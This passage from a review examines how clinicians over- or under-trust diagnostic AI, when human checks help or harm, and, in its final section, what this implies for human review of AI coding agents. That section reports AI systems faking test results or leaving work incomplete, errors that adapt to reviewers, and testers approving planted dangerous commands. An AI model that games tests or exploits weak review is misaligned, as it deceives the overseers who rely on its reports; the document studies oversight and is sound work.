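Keeping the AI's result on file made the radiologists more likely to follow it when it was wrong. The researchers suggest that agreeing with the AI feels safer when any disagreement will be recorded.

The evidence for this is thin. The difference was statistically significant for false alarms but not for missed cancers. Five radiologists each read eight false alarms, so a difference of 5.5 percentage points is only about two of 40 readings, and the reported significance is surprising. The radiologists knew that nobody could sue them, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation, so the effect could be larger in a real hospital.

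The boxes significantly reduced missed cancers but not false alarms. This is surprising because X-rays that the AI called normal had no boxes. The researchers suggest that boxes on the abnormal X-rays saved the radiologists effort, which they then put into searching the others. But the box session always came last, so the radiologists may have improved because they had become familiar with the X-rays or with wrong AI results. Familiarity is a less likely explanation for the differences between kept and deleted results, because roughly half of those comparisons ran in each order.

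Hospitals probably should not delete AI results to make it easier for clinicians to disagree. They need the results to investigate missed cancers and work out how often the AI is wrong. It might be better to keep the results and make clear that clinicians may overrule the AI if they state a reason, though the experiment did not test this.

Telling radiologists that someone will score their work does not seem to be enough. In one study, researchers told every radiologist that a senior colleague would compare their performance with the others', and wrong results still misled them. The warning may have helped a little, but the study can't show whether it did because every group received it.

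### Warnings and AI-literacy courses

Papers on automation bias recommend training more readily than any other remedy. Leroy and colleagues, for example, conclude that their autism software needs to come with AI-literacy training, but they did not test any. The earlier Lahore trial showed only that 20 hours of training did not stop planted errors from misleading physicians.

The best test of a simple warning is the second half of the experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues. Before reading the mammograms, some radiologists watched a video about the pitfalls of medical AI, its strengths, or both, and others watched no video. The videos made no significant difference to their errors.

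A moderate benefit could have gone undetected. The 92 radiologists were split into seven groups of about 13, and each radiologist saw eight wrong suggestions. Even if all the answers were independent, a comparison of two groups that size would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it were about 17 points or more. But the radiologists had just watched the video, so any effect should have been at its strongest.

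It is unclear whether a tutorial about a specific product works better than a general warning. In *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust*, radiologists received different introductions to an AI that finds lung nodules on CT scans. The type of introduction did not significantly affect how they used its advice, but they changed their follow-up recommendation in only 12 of 140 assessments, so a difference would have been hard to detect.

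These results make sense if clinicians already know that AI can be wrong. A general warning doesn't help a radiologist find which of 50 films the AI has misread. Practising on the AI's actual mistakes could teach her what to look for, and the process-control trainees described earlier did check more after seeing their aid fail. No published trial seems to have taken clinicians who completed an AI-literacy course or practised on AI errors and compared them with an untrained group on new errors weeks later.

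### Comparing the effects

The experiments use different measures, but for some we can roughly compare what share of the harm from wrong advice each remedy removed. For the chest X-rays, harm means the errors beyond those the radiologists made without AI.

| Remedy | Participants | Harm without it | Harm with it | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps on mammograms | 6 | 36.1% of wrong ratings followed | 17.8% | 51% |
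| Explanations on chest X-rays | 457 | 11.3 points of accuracy lost | 9.1 points | 20% |
| Boxes on chest X-rays | 5 | 30.3 points more cancers missed | 18.0 points | 41% |
| Deleting the AI's result | 5 | 30.3 points more cancers missed | 24.0 points | 21% |

The two smallest experiments produced the largest effects, and both tested the remedy last. The estimate from the 457 clinicians is the most trustworthy, but its confidence interval ranges from increasing the harm by about a quarter to reducing it by nearly two thirds.

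Only one of these experiments compared keeping the AI's result with deleting it, and only one tested warning videos. In both, each radiologist tried a given condition in a single session. More studies have tested heatmaps, but most of those also covered only one or a few sessions. Radiologists who see a heatmap on every film for a year might get better at reading heatmaps or might stop looking at them.

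Boxes and citations are still worth showing because they help clinicians accept right answers. A calibrated confidence score may also be worth showing if the hospital keeps checking it against real outcomes. But even with all of these and a training course, a hospital has no good reason to assume that its clinicians will catch most of the AI's errors.

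## When does a human check stop adding safety?

Most of the measures above try to strengthen the clinician's check. Some researchers would instead use a weak check only in the cases where it helps most, or drop it. A clinician who overrules an AI may correct an error, but she may also replace a right answer with a wrong one. If the AI is more accurate than she is and she can't tell when it is wrong, overruling it will usually introduce more errors than it corrects.

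### Errors corrected and answers spoiled

Suppose the AI is wrong in a share e of cases. The clinician corrects a share c of its wrong answers, which is her catch rate, and spoils a share s of its right ones. Her check reduces the total number of errors only if

e × c > (1 − e) × s

If the AI is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases and a clinician overrules a tenth of its answers at random, she changes 5 wrong answers and 95 right ones. Even if all 5 changes are corrections, errors rise from 50 to 140. To break even, she would have to be 19 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to change a right one. If the AI were wrong in 10 of 1,000 cases, she would have to be 99 times as likely.

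The dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues provides enough counts to test this condition on real physicians. Across 736 answers, the language model CORA was right 644 times, while the physicians who had seen its answers were right 608 times. They corrected 31 of its 92 errors (c = 34%) but gave a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 cases where it was right (s = 10%), mostly by sticking to their own first mistake. The physicians could somewhat tell good advice from bad, as they were three times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to reject a right one. But with an AI this accurate, they needed to be seven times as likely just to match its accuracy.

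The table applies the same two rates to AIs of different quality.

| AI errors per 1,000 cases | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 101 | 73 | 272 |
| 125 (CORA) | 42 | 91 | 174 |
| 20 | 7 | 102 | 115 |

At these rates, the check helps only if the AI is wrong more than about 24% of the time. CORA might well be wrong that often in practice. The physicians' questions came from existing exam-style tests. On open-ended questions about newly published cases, CORA with a Llama 4 model was right only 62% of the time, though the change of format may explain part of the drop.

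A sensible clinician would also overrule a more accurate AI less often. The perfectly calculating reader from the earlier section on rare errors never does net harm, but when only 1 in 100 outputs is wrong, she corrects so few errors that checking is hardly worth her time.

Suppose a diagnostic AI is wrong in a fraction e of cases. The clinician checking it corrects a fraction c of those errors, but also changes a fraction s of the AI's correct answers to wrong ones. If an error she corrects would have done k times as much harm as one she introduces, her check adds safety when k × e × c exceeds (1 − e) × s.

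### How radiologists combine the AI's evidence with their own

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) tested whether clinicians give an AI's answer the right weight. They had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients, with or without an AI's predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history. The AI's predictions used only the X-ray, but they were more accurate than those of 78% of the radiologists.

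Seeing the AI's predictions did not improve the radiologists' average accuracy, although their estimates moved towards the AI's. Their accuracy rose when the AI predicted with high confidence that an abnormality was absent and fell when its prediction was uncertain. Seeing the clinical history, however, reduced their average error by 4%.

To explain this, the team modelled how each radiologist updated her estimate:

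log odds with the AI = b × AI's evidence + d × her own log odds

Ideally, b and d would both be 1, and "AI's evidence" would include only what the AI adds to what the radiologist already knows. The team estimated b at 0.26 and d at 0.87, so the radiologists gave the AI too little weight. They also treated its evidence as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

Suppose a faint shadow leads a radiologist to put the odds of an abnormality at 1 to 2, or 33%, and the AI's evidence, taken by itself, multiplies the odds by four. She should move to 67% if that evidence is entirely new, but stay at 33% if the AI has only detected the same shadow. With the estimated weights she moves to about 44%, which is too low in the first case and too high in the second. Counting the same shadow twice can make her decisions worse on average than without the AI, but giving new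 evidence too little weight would not, because she would still move in the right direction.

Agarwal and colleagues call the first mistake automation neglect. The same clinician can show both automation neglect and automation bias, following the AI too seldom when it is right and too often when it is wrong. The experiments with planted errors mostly measured automation bias.

The team then calculated who should decide each case, assuming a radiologist's reading costs $10. If missing an abnormality costs less than about $100, the AI should decide almost everything. If it costs far more, radiologists should take part in about half of the cases but see the AI's prediction in only a few.

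That conclusion depends on the particular AI and how people used it. The radiologists had seen 50 examples of its output beforehand but did not have months of experience working with it. The reference answers were the pooled opinions of five chest specialists rather than confirmed diagnoses. Agarwal and colleagues also calculate that if radiologists combined the evidence correctly, they should work with the AI on many more cases, so better training could change the result.

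### Choosing who does the checking

A 2024 reanalysis of data from 140 radiologists, which Agarwal and colleagues cite, suggests that a hospital would not solve the problem by having its most experienced radiologists check the AI. The AI's effect on a radiologist's average error, measured on a scale from 0 to 100, ranged from an increase of 1.3 points to a reduction of 1.4 points. Neither years of experience, specialising in chest imaging, previous use of AI nor accuracy without the AI predicted who would benefit.

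Weaker radiologists seemed to gain more when the researchers measured unaided accuracy and improvement on the same cases. The pattern disappeared when they used separate cases, which suggests regression to the mean. The copilot simulation described earlier, in which the weakest physicians seemed to gain most, may have the same problem.

This is consistent with the mammography experiments in which experienced readers followed fewer wrong ratings. An experienced reader who also rejects more right advice may gain no more from the AI than a beginner. A hospital that wants to know whose checks add safety therefore has to measure how often each person corrects the AI's errors and how often they change its right answers to wrong ones.

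### Physicians and language models since 2024

The 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues is the best-known example of a model outperforming the physicians who used it. Twenty-five physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76% on difficult written cases, and 25 without it had 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The comparison somewhat favoured the model, because the researchers had refined their prompts while the physicians had no training in how to prompt it. The size of its lead over the physicians without AI was also uncertain (95% confidence interval 2 to 30 points), since it answered only six cases, three times each.

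Later trials have found larger benefits for physicians. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, 92 physicians made decisions about tests and treatment. Those with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer, and did not automatically outperform GPT-4 alone, according to the summary of the trial in *AI Consilium* (2026). Physicians in Everett's trial also improved with the AI's help but did not outperform the model.

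The most informative recent trial tested a much newer model, GPT-5.4. The trial, reported in the 2026 revision of *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), gave 101 US physicians real questions that other doctors had sent to specialists. Physicians with access to GPT-5.4 wrote better treatment plans than those with conventional resources, but they still scored below leading models working alone and often left out valuable recommendations that GPT-5.4 had made.

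According to Wu and colleagues, adding those recommendations to the physicians' plans would have produced better results than either the physicians or the AI achieved. That is probably an upper limit, because a physician can't easily tell which recommendations are valuable. But it shows that the physicians knew things the model had missed, so removing the physicians would also lose that knowledge.

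How much a check helps also depends on the kind of error. Across the AI systems Wu and colleagues tested, more than 80% of the potentially severe errors were omissions. A physician who reviews a model's plan line by line may catch a dangerous drug but overlook a missing blood test. She would probably add more safety by first listing what she thinks the patient needs and then comparing her list with the model's plan.

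Newer tools do not always make physicians more accurate. MedPage Today (2026) reports a randomised trial of Prof. Valmed, a language model that European regulators have cleared for diagnosis. Physicians solved rheumatology cases faster with it, but with almost the same accuracy. *RareLens* (2026), a study of AI for rare diseases, found that its model helped physicians substantially, but that physicians using it still performed worse than the model alone. It also cites a review of 106 studies in which people working with AI were, on average, less accurate than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. This tended to happen when the AI was better than the person.

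All of these comparisons used written cases or existing records. In a clinic, someone still has to examine the patient and decide which facts to record, and a model's score on a finished case does not measure that.

### Dividing the cases instead

Pranav Rajpurkar, a co-author of the radiology experiment, and the cardiologist Eric Topol argue that AI and radiologists should have separate roles. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* describes their three models:

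- The AI works first, for example by summarising the patient's record, and the radiologist then interprets the scan.
- The radiologist interprets the scan first, and the AI then drafts the report and suggests follow-up.
- The AI handles some cases alone, radiologists handle others alone, and they share the rest.

Only the third removes the human check from a diagnosis. In the other two, somebody still has to notice if the AI leaves an earlier cancer out of the summary or changes a finding in the report.

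Screening data can show how much a human check adds for different groups of cases. *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* applied an AI to 122,969 past Norwegian examinations and scored each from 1 to 10 for suspicion of cancer. Two radiologists had read each examination, recalling 3.2% of the women and finding cancer in 0.61%. If nobody had read the examinations that scored 1 to 5, about half of the total, the recall rate would have fallen to 2.6% and the cancer detection rate to 0.60%.

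Per 10,000 women, the radiologists' reading of that half therefore found about one cancer and recalled about 59 healthy women. Leaving aside the work of reading, the check was worthwhile only if missing a cancer is at least 59 times as bad as a needless recall, though rounding makes that figure very approximate. Among examinations that scored 6 to 9, the radiologists found about seven cancers and recalled about 133 healthy women, or 19 for each cancer.

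Verboom and colleagues sorted examinations by how certain the AI's rating was as well as how suspicious it rated them. In their simulation, described in RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), the AI decided alone when its rating was certain, and two radiologists read all other examinations. The team set the thresholds on half of 41,469 Dutch examinations and tested them on the other half.

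The AI was certain about 38% of the examinations. The simulated programme found 6.6 cancers and recalled 23.6 women per 1,000 examinations, compared with 6.7 and 23.9 when radiologists read them all. On the examinations where it was certain, the AI's sensitivity was 85.4%, slightly below the radiologists' 88.9%. This approach keeps the human check where e is largest and corrections are easiest to justify. However, in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, Verboom told Allegretto that radiologists also made more mistakes on the examinations where the AI was uncertain.

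Most women want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram, and Verboom suggests that radiologists could also review the women whom the AI flags for recall. The AI alone would have made 19% of the recall decisions, so reviewing them would add only four or five readings per 1,000 examinations. It would prevent some false alarms but would not help a woman with cancer whose mammogram the AI confidently classified as normal.

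### What the MASAI trial changed

Sweden's MASAI trial tested a more cautious division of work on real patients. Its AI scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that this reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

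*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, January 2026) gives the trial's final results. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% with standard double reading, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Cancers found between screening rounds were 12% less common with AI support (95% confidence interval 35% less common to 18% more common). This narrowly ruled out an increase of 20% or more, which is what the trial was designed to do.

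The rise in sensitivity may overstate the benefit to patients. AI support increased the number of cancers found at screening by much more than it reduced the number that surfaced before the next round, so most of the extra cancers would not have surfaced in that time. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm.

The MASAI trial is strong evidence that a screening programme can drop the second human reading for most women if an AI supports the first. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial is not evidence for dropping the first reading too. It also can't separate the effect of the AI sorting the mammograms from the effect of it marking suspicious areas on them.

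Many Swedish regions have already begun using AI support. The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that the EDITH trial in England has started recruiting. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) says the trial will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years.

### Reasons to keep the clinician

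Clinicians often know things that the AI doesn't. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a cloudy area on a chest X-ray, which could be fluid, pus or blood. A persistent cough points to pneumonia, while its absence makes cancer more likely. In their experiment, the radiologists' estimates contained useful information that the AI's prediction didn't. But even combining the two perfectly would have raised the area under the curve only from 0.85 for the AI alone to 0.88. Clinicians' advantage will shrink if hospitals give the AI the patient's record, but it won't disappear as long as some of what they learn at the bedside goes unrecorded.

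An AI that outperforms clinicians in one hospital may not do so in another, or in the same hospital two years later. Verboom told AJMC (2025) that her numbers probably would not carry over exactly to other countries. Wu and colleagues changed case details in ways that should not have affected the right recommendations, and every model did worse. If an AI's error rate rose from 2% to 30%, the check in the table above would go from harmful to helpful.

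That is a good reason to be able to restore a check quickly, but a weak reason to keep a harmful one in the meantime. When the AI's error rate is 2%, the physicians in the table add 95 errors per 1,000 cases. A hospital could instead have clinicians regularly read a random sample of the AI's cases without seeing its answers, investigate disagreements, and restore the check if the AI gets worse. This would require staff who can still do the work unaided, which is why skills need to be kept in reserve.

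Someone also has to be accountable for the decision. Agarwal and colleagues mention considerable legal and regulatory obstacles to full automation, and Wu and colleagues note that developers expect physicians to take responsibility for every output. But a physician who can't detect the AI's errors does little to protect the patient by taking responsibility for its outputs. A hospital or manufacturer could accept responsibility for the cases the AI decides alone. Rajpurkar and Topol propose clinical certification for such systems, perhaps by independent bodies, because regulators like the FDA don't usually assess how a product fits into a hospital's workflow.

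Removing routine cases also changes the remaining work. If nobody read the lower-scoring half of the Norwegian examinations, the cancer rate in the rest would roughly double, to about 12 per 1,000. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that such sorting could make radiologists recall more women without realising it, which is the reverse of the prevalence effect. In Verboom's simulation, the cancer rate hardly changed (8.6 per 1,000 uncertain examinations and 9.8 per 1,000 certain ones), but the remaining films were harder to read.

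The simulations assume that radiologists would read the remaining films as well as they do now, but with less practice they might read them less well. With 38% fewer films, a radiologist who reads 8,000 a year would be left with about 4,950, just below the British minimum. A programme could keep individual caseloads up by employing fewer radiologists, but it would then have fewer people to call on if the AI failed. Trainees may lose most, because they learn what healthy tissue looks like from the easy films that the AI would take over. MASAI does not show whether reading skills decline, because it measured screening results, not how well the radiologists could read without AI afterwards.

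## How far does the clinical evidence apply to the oversight of other capable AI?

Like clinicians, software engineers check AI's work when they review code written by AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task in many steps with little direction. Plans for making advanced AI safe often assume that people will keep reviewing its work after it outperforms them. Researchers call the problem of how to do this scalable oversight. AI companies face a larger version of it than the physicians who turned many of CORA's right answers into wrong ones. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of each company's new code.

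### What medicine has in its favour

A clinic is a fairly good place to oversee AI. The overseers have years of training and a licence they can lose. The task has clear limits, since a radiologist only has to decide whether a mammogram calls for further tests. A biopsy or a later diagnosis often reveals who was right. Medicine also recorded detection rates long before AI, so researchers can see whether those rates change. Even with these advantages, Taib's readers found only 39% of the cancers that the AI missed, and the three colonoscopy studies have not settled whether AI erodes skill.

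Oversight of AI is not necessarily worse in every field outside medicine. An engineer can test a program and undo a bad change, often within minutes, whereas a radiologist may wait years to learn that she missed a cancer and can't undo the delay.

### Does overseeing an agent wear people down?

Mitchell and colleagues think that supervising AI agents is harder than checking a single prediction and that "oversight degrades the overseer". A person using an agent has to do her own work with it while judging whether each step is safe. The agent also produces plans and actions faster than she can read them, which encourages the approval fatigue described earlier. As she does less of the work herself, she loses the knowledge she needs to judge it.

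If developers train an AI agent on users' approvals, careless approvals reward work that is easy to approve, whether or not it is right. The agent's later mistakes would then be harder to notice. None of the clinical experiments tested this feedback loop.

The argument is plausible, but the paper reports no new measurements. Some of its evidence for lasting skill loss comes from medicine, so it can't independently confirm that the clinical findings apply elsewhere. The paper also relies on a study of brain activity in people writing essays with a language model. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, point out that this study had only 54 participants and that a published comment has documented problems in its analysis. They consider AI's effect on unaided skill an open question, partly because reviews covering more than 100 classroom studies found that calculators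 improved students' mathematics.

Lenharo describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated (non-AI) system for more than a decade. When they lost it, they could no longer do several routine tasks. They are a closer comparison than calculator users, since nobody has to check a calculator's arithmetic.

### Open-ended work

Skill should fade faster in open-ended agent work than in a clinic. A radiologist with AI still looks at every film, but an engineer who hands whole tasks to an agent may stop writing and debugging code. She might stay more attentive, though, because her work is more varied than reading a long run of normal mammograms. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its requests for permission to take a single action. Users may have rejected many of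 those plans just because they wanted something different, but the rejections suggest that people read the plans.

An engineer also has to keep learning, because software changes much faster than anatomy. If she doesn't, she could become a worse overseer without forgetting anything. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether AI help interferes with this learning. They gave 52 software engineers up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio, a code library that none of them had used. A randomly chosen half could use an assistant, built on GPT-4o, that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

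The engineers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, and those who had not averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill an overseer needs most. The AI group was not significantly faster.

How engineers used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Twelve who mostly let it write or fix their code averaged about 33% on the quiz, while another twelve who asked it to explain things averaged about 69%, as good as the group without AI. But the engineers chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may already have been more curious or more able.

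This experiment is closer to the studies of trainee endoscopists than to the Polish study, because it measured a failure to learn rather than a loss of skill. It covered one session, and the quiz followed within minutes. The average effect varies across other trials. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes one with 211 people in which access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. It also describes trials with 1,222 people in total in which assistance lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42. In those trials the harm was concentrated among people who asked for solutions instead of hints, much as in Shen and Tamkin's experiment. Today's agents do far more of the work than GPT-4o did, and Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with agents because users don't have to think through each question.

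### More output than people can read

A coding agent creates more code to review, whereas an AI that reads mammograms does not increase the number of patients. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers for 28 months at a software company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. By the end, about 90% of pull requests (proposed changes to the code) carried the company's label for AI authorship. The number of pull requests had tripled, but the number of reviewers had grown only by half.

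The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from 19% to 84%. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many without comment as before. So people seem to have done the same amount of careful reviewing, spread over far more code.

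Open-source projects show a similar pattern. Bodkin and colleagues compared early 2024 with spring 2026 across more than 2,000 code repositories from AI developers. Human comments per 1,000 lines fell to 36% of their earlier rate on changes with signs of AI use, and to 46% on other changes. Over the same period, the typical regular contributor submitted nearly three times as much code. Multiplying the comment rate by the amount of code suggests that the total number of comments per contributor stayed about the same, although the two figures don't cover exactly the same code changes.

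Some of the most alarming figures on human review of AI-written code are weaker evidence of neglect than they seem. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents and found visible human participation in only 16%. But in repositories that had pull requests from both agents and people, humans took part in 30% of the agents' and 31% of the people's. The count also leaves out anyone who read the code and approved it silently. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code, so when people do review AI code, they don't seem to give it less care.

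High volume should therefore weaken oversight faster than it does in clinics, even if no reviewer becomes less skilled or less diligent. He et al. found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But that measure would miss flaws that take years to surface.

None of these studies measured how many errors the reviewers caught. Anthropic measured this for a narrower task, approving an agent's commands. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, once in each session, replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers refused it only 13.6% of the time. They refused about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different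 people.

An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had refused 6 (5%) of the 116 it let through. Requiring approval from both the testers and the check would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%. As with faint tumours, people did worst on the cases that the machine also missed.

Anthropic sells the automated check, and its testers had no project of their own to protect. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers or the check refused safe commands in the experiment. The result depends heavily on the set-up. In the browser game described in scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, players caught about two thirds of the threats, presumably because they were looking for them.

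In everyday use, many people stop checking an AI agent's individual steps. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that more experienced users do so more often. Some of this may be sensible, because the agent is usually right and the user can still inspect the finished work.

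### Outputs that nobody can score later

Many outputs of capable AI are never clearly shown to be right or wrong. If an agent recommends a research direction and the project fails, the advice may have been wrong or the team unlucky. A lack of feedback could slow one kind of decline, since people in laboratory searches became less reluctant to report rare targets when nobody told them their results. But a reviewer who never learns what she missed can't correct misplaced trust or notice that her own judgement is getting worse. On balance, oversight of such work will probably decay faster than in clinics, and managers may not notice.

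Code is an intermediate case because some errors surface much sooner than others. A crash reveals an error at once, so engineers should stay better informed about ordinary bugs than radiologists are about missed cancers, but a security flaw can stay hidden for years.

### Errors that may not be accidental

Diagnostic software that misses a tumour isn't trying to hide the error, but agents' errors are harder to interpret. Bodkin and colleagues cite cases in which AI systems left work incomplete or faked test results. Such behaviour doesn't require anything like human intent, because training that rewards apparent success can favour errors that reviewers overlook.

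If an agent's errors adapt to its reviewers in this way, oversight could weaken quickly even if the reviewers stay as skilled and alert as before. A catch rate measured on accidental errors would then overstate how well oversight protects people.

Reviewers' vigilance may decay more slowly after they find evidence that an agent concealed a failure. Catching one accidental error should make a reviewer warier only for a while, but evidence of concealment casts doubt on the agent's past work and on other copies of the same model, and it makes later good behaviour less reassuring. Reviewers would then have good reason to stay wary for longer, though no one seems to have tested whether they do.

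### Methods that transfer, and numbers that don't

The most useful practice to borrow from medicine is the unaided baseline, a measure of how well people perform without AI. A software company could test its engineers, without AI, on known faults in old code before it adopts an agent, and every year afterwards. Someone would have to supervise the test, because in Shen and Tamkin's first two pilot studies, between a quarter and a third of the participants who were told not to use AI used it anyway.

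Bodkin and colleagues propose a different unaided test for AI companies, which they call a comprehension audit. Independent auditors pick a piece of research or software and question the team responsible for it, much as examiners question a doctoral student. The team may not use AI to answer. If nobody can explain an important part, the company has to pause any release that depends on it until someone can.

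If a quarter of all projects would fail an audit, auditing 17 at random would give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the same chance would require 90 audits. No company has tried the scheme yet. The scheme would measure understanding rather than the catch rate, so a team could explain its design well and still overlook a serious bug.

Known-error tests can fill that gap, and they should be easier to run on software than on patients. A company can plant a fault in a proposed change and block the change from release until someone removes the fault. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses a fault could take a break, switch tasks or be retrained. As in hospitals, the tests cover only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant, and this limitation matters more if real errors change in response to the reviewers.

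Companies should also track the results for months or years, as endoscopy clinics track their adenoma detection rates. He et al. could show the shift away from human review only because they had 28 months of records, starting before most developers used AI. A company that also recorded how many planted faults its reviewers caught could tell whether they were missing more or only commenting less.

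The clinical percentages don't carry over to the oversight of other AI. Neither Taib's 32-point fall in sensitivity nor the six-point fall in Poland predicts how many bugs an engineer will miss. The reassuring results don't carry over either. British screening readers stayed accurate through long sessions, but reading films is very different from approving a long series of requests from an agent.

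Conversely, Anthropic's 13.6% figure can't be used to estimate how often a radiologist will catch an AI's mistake, because reading the film is the radiologist's main task, while the testers were interrupted in the middle of theirs.
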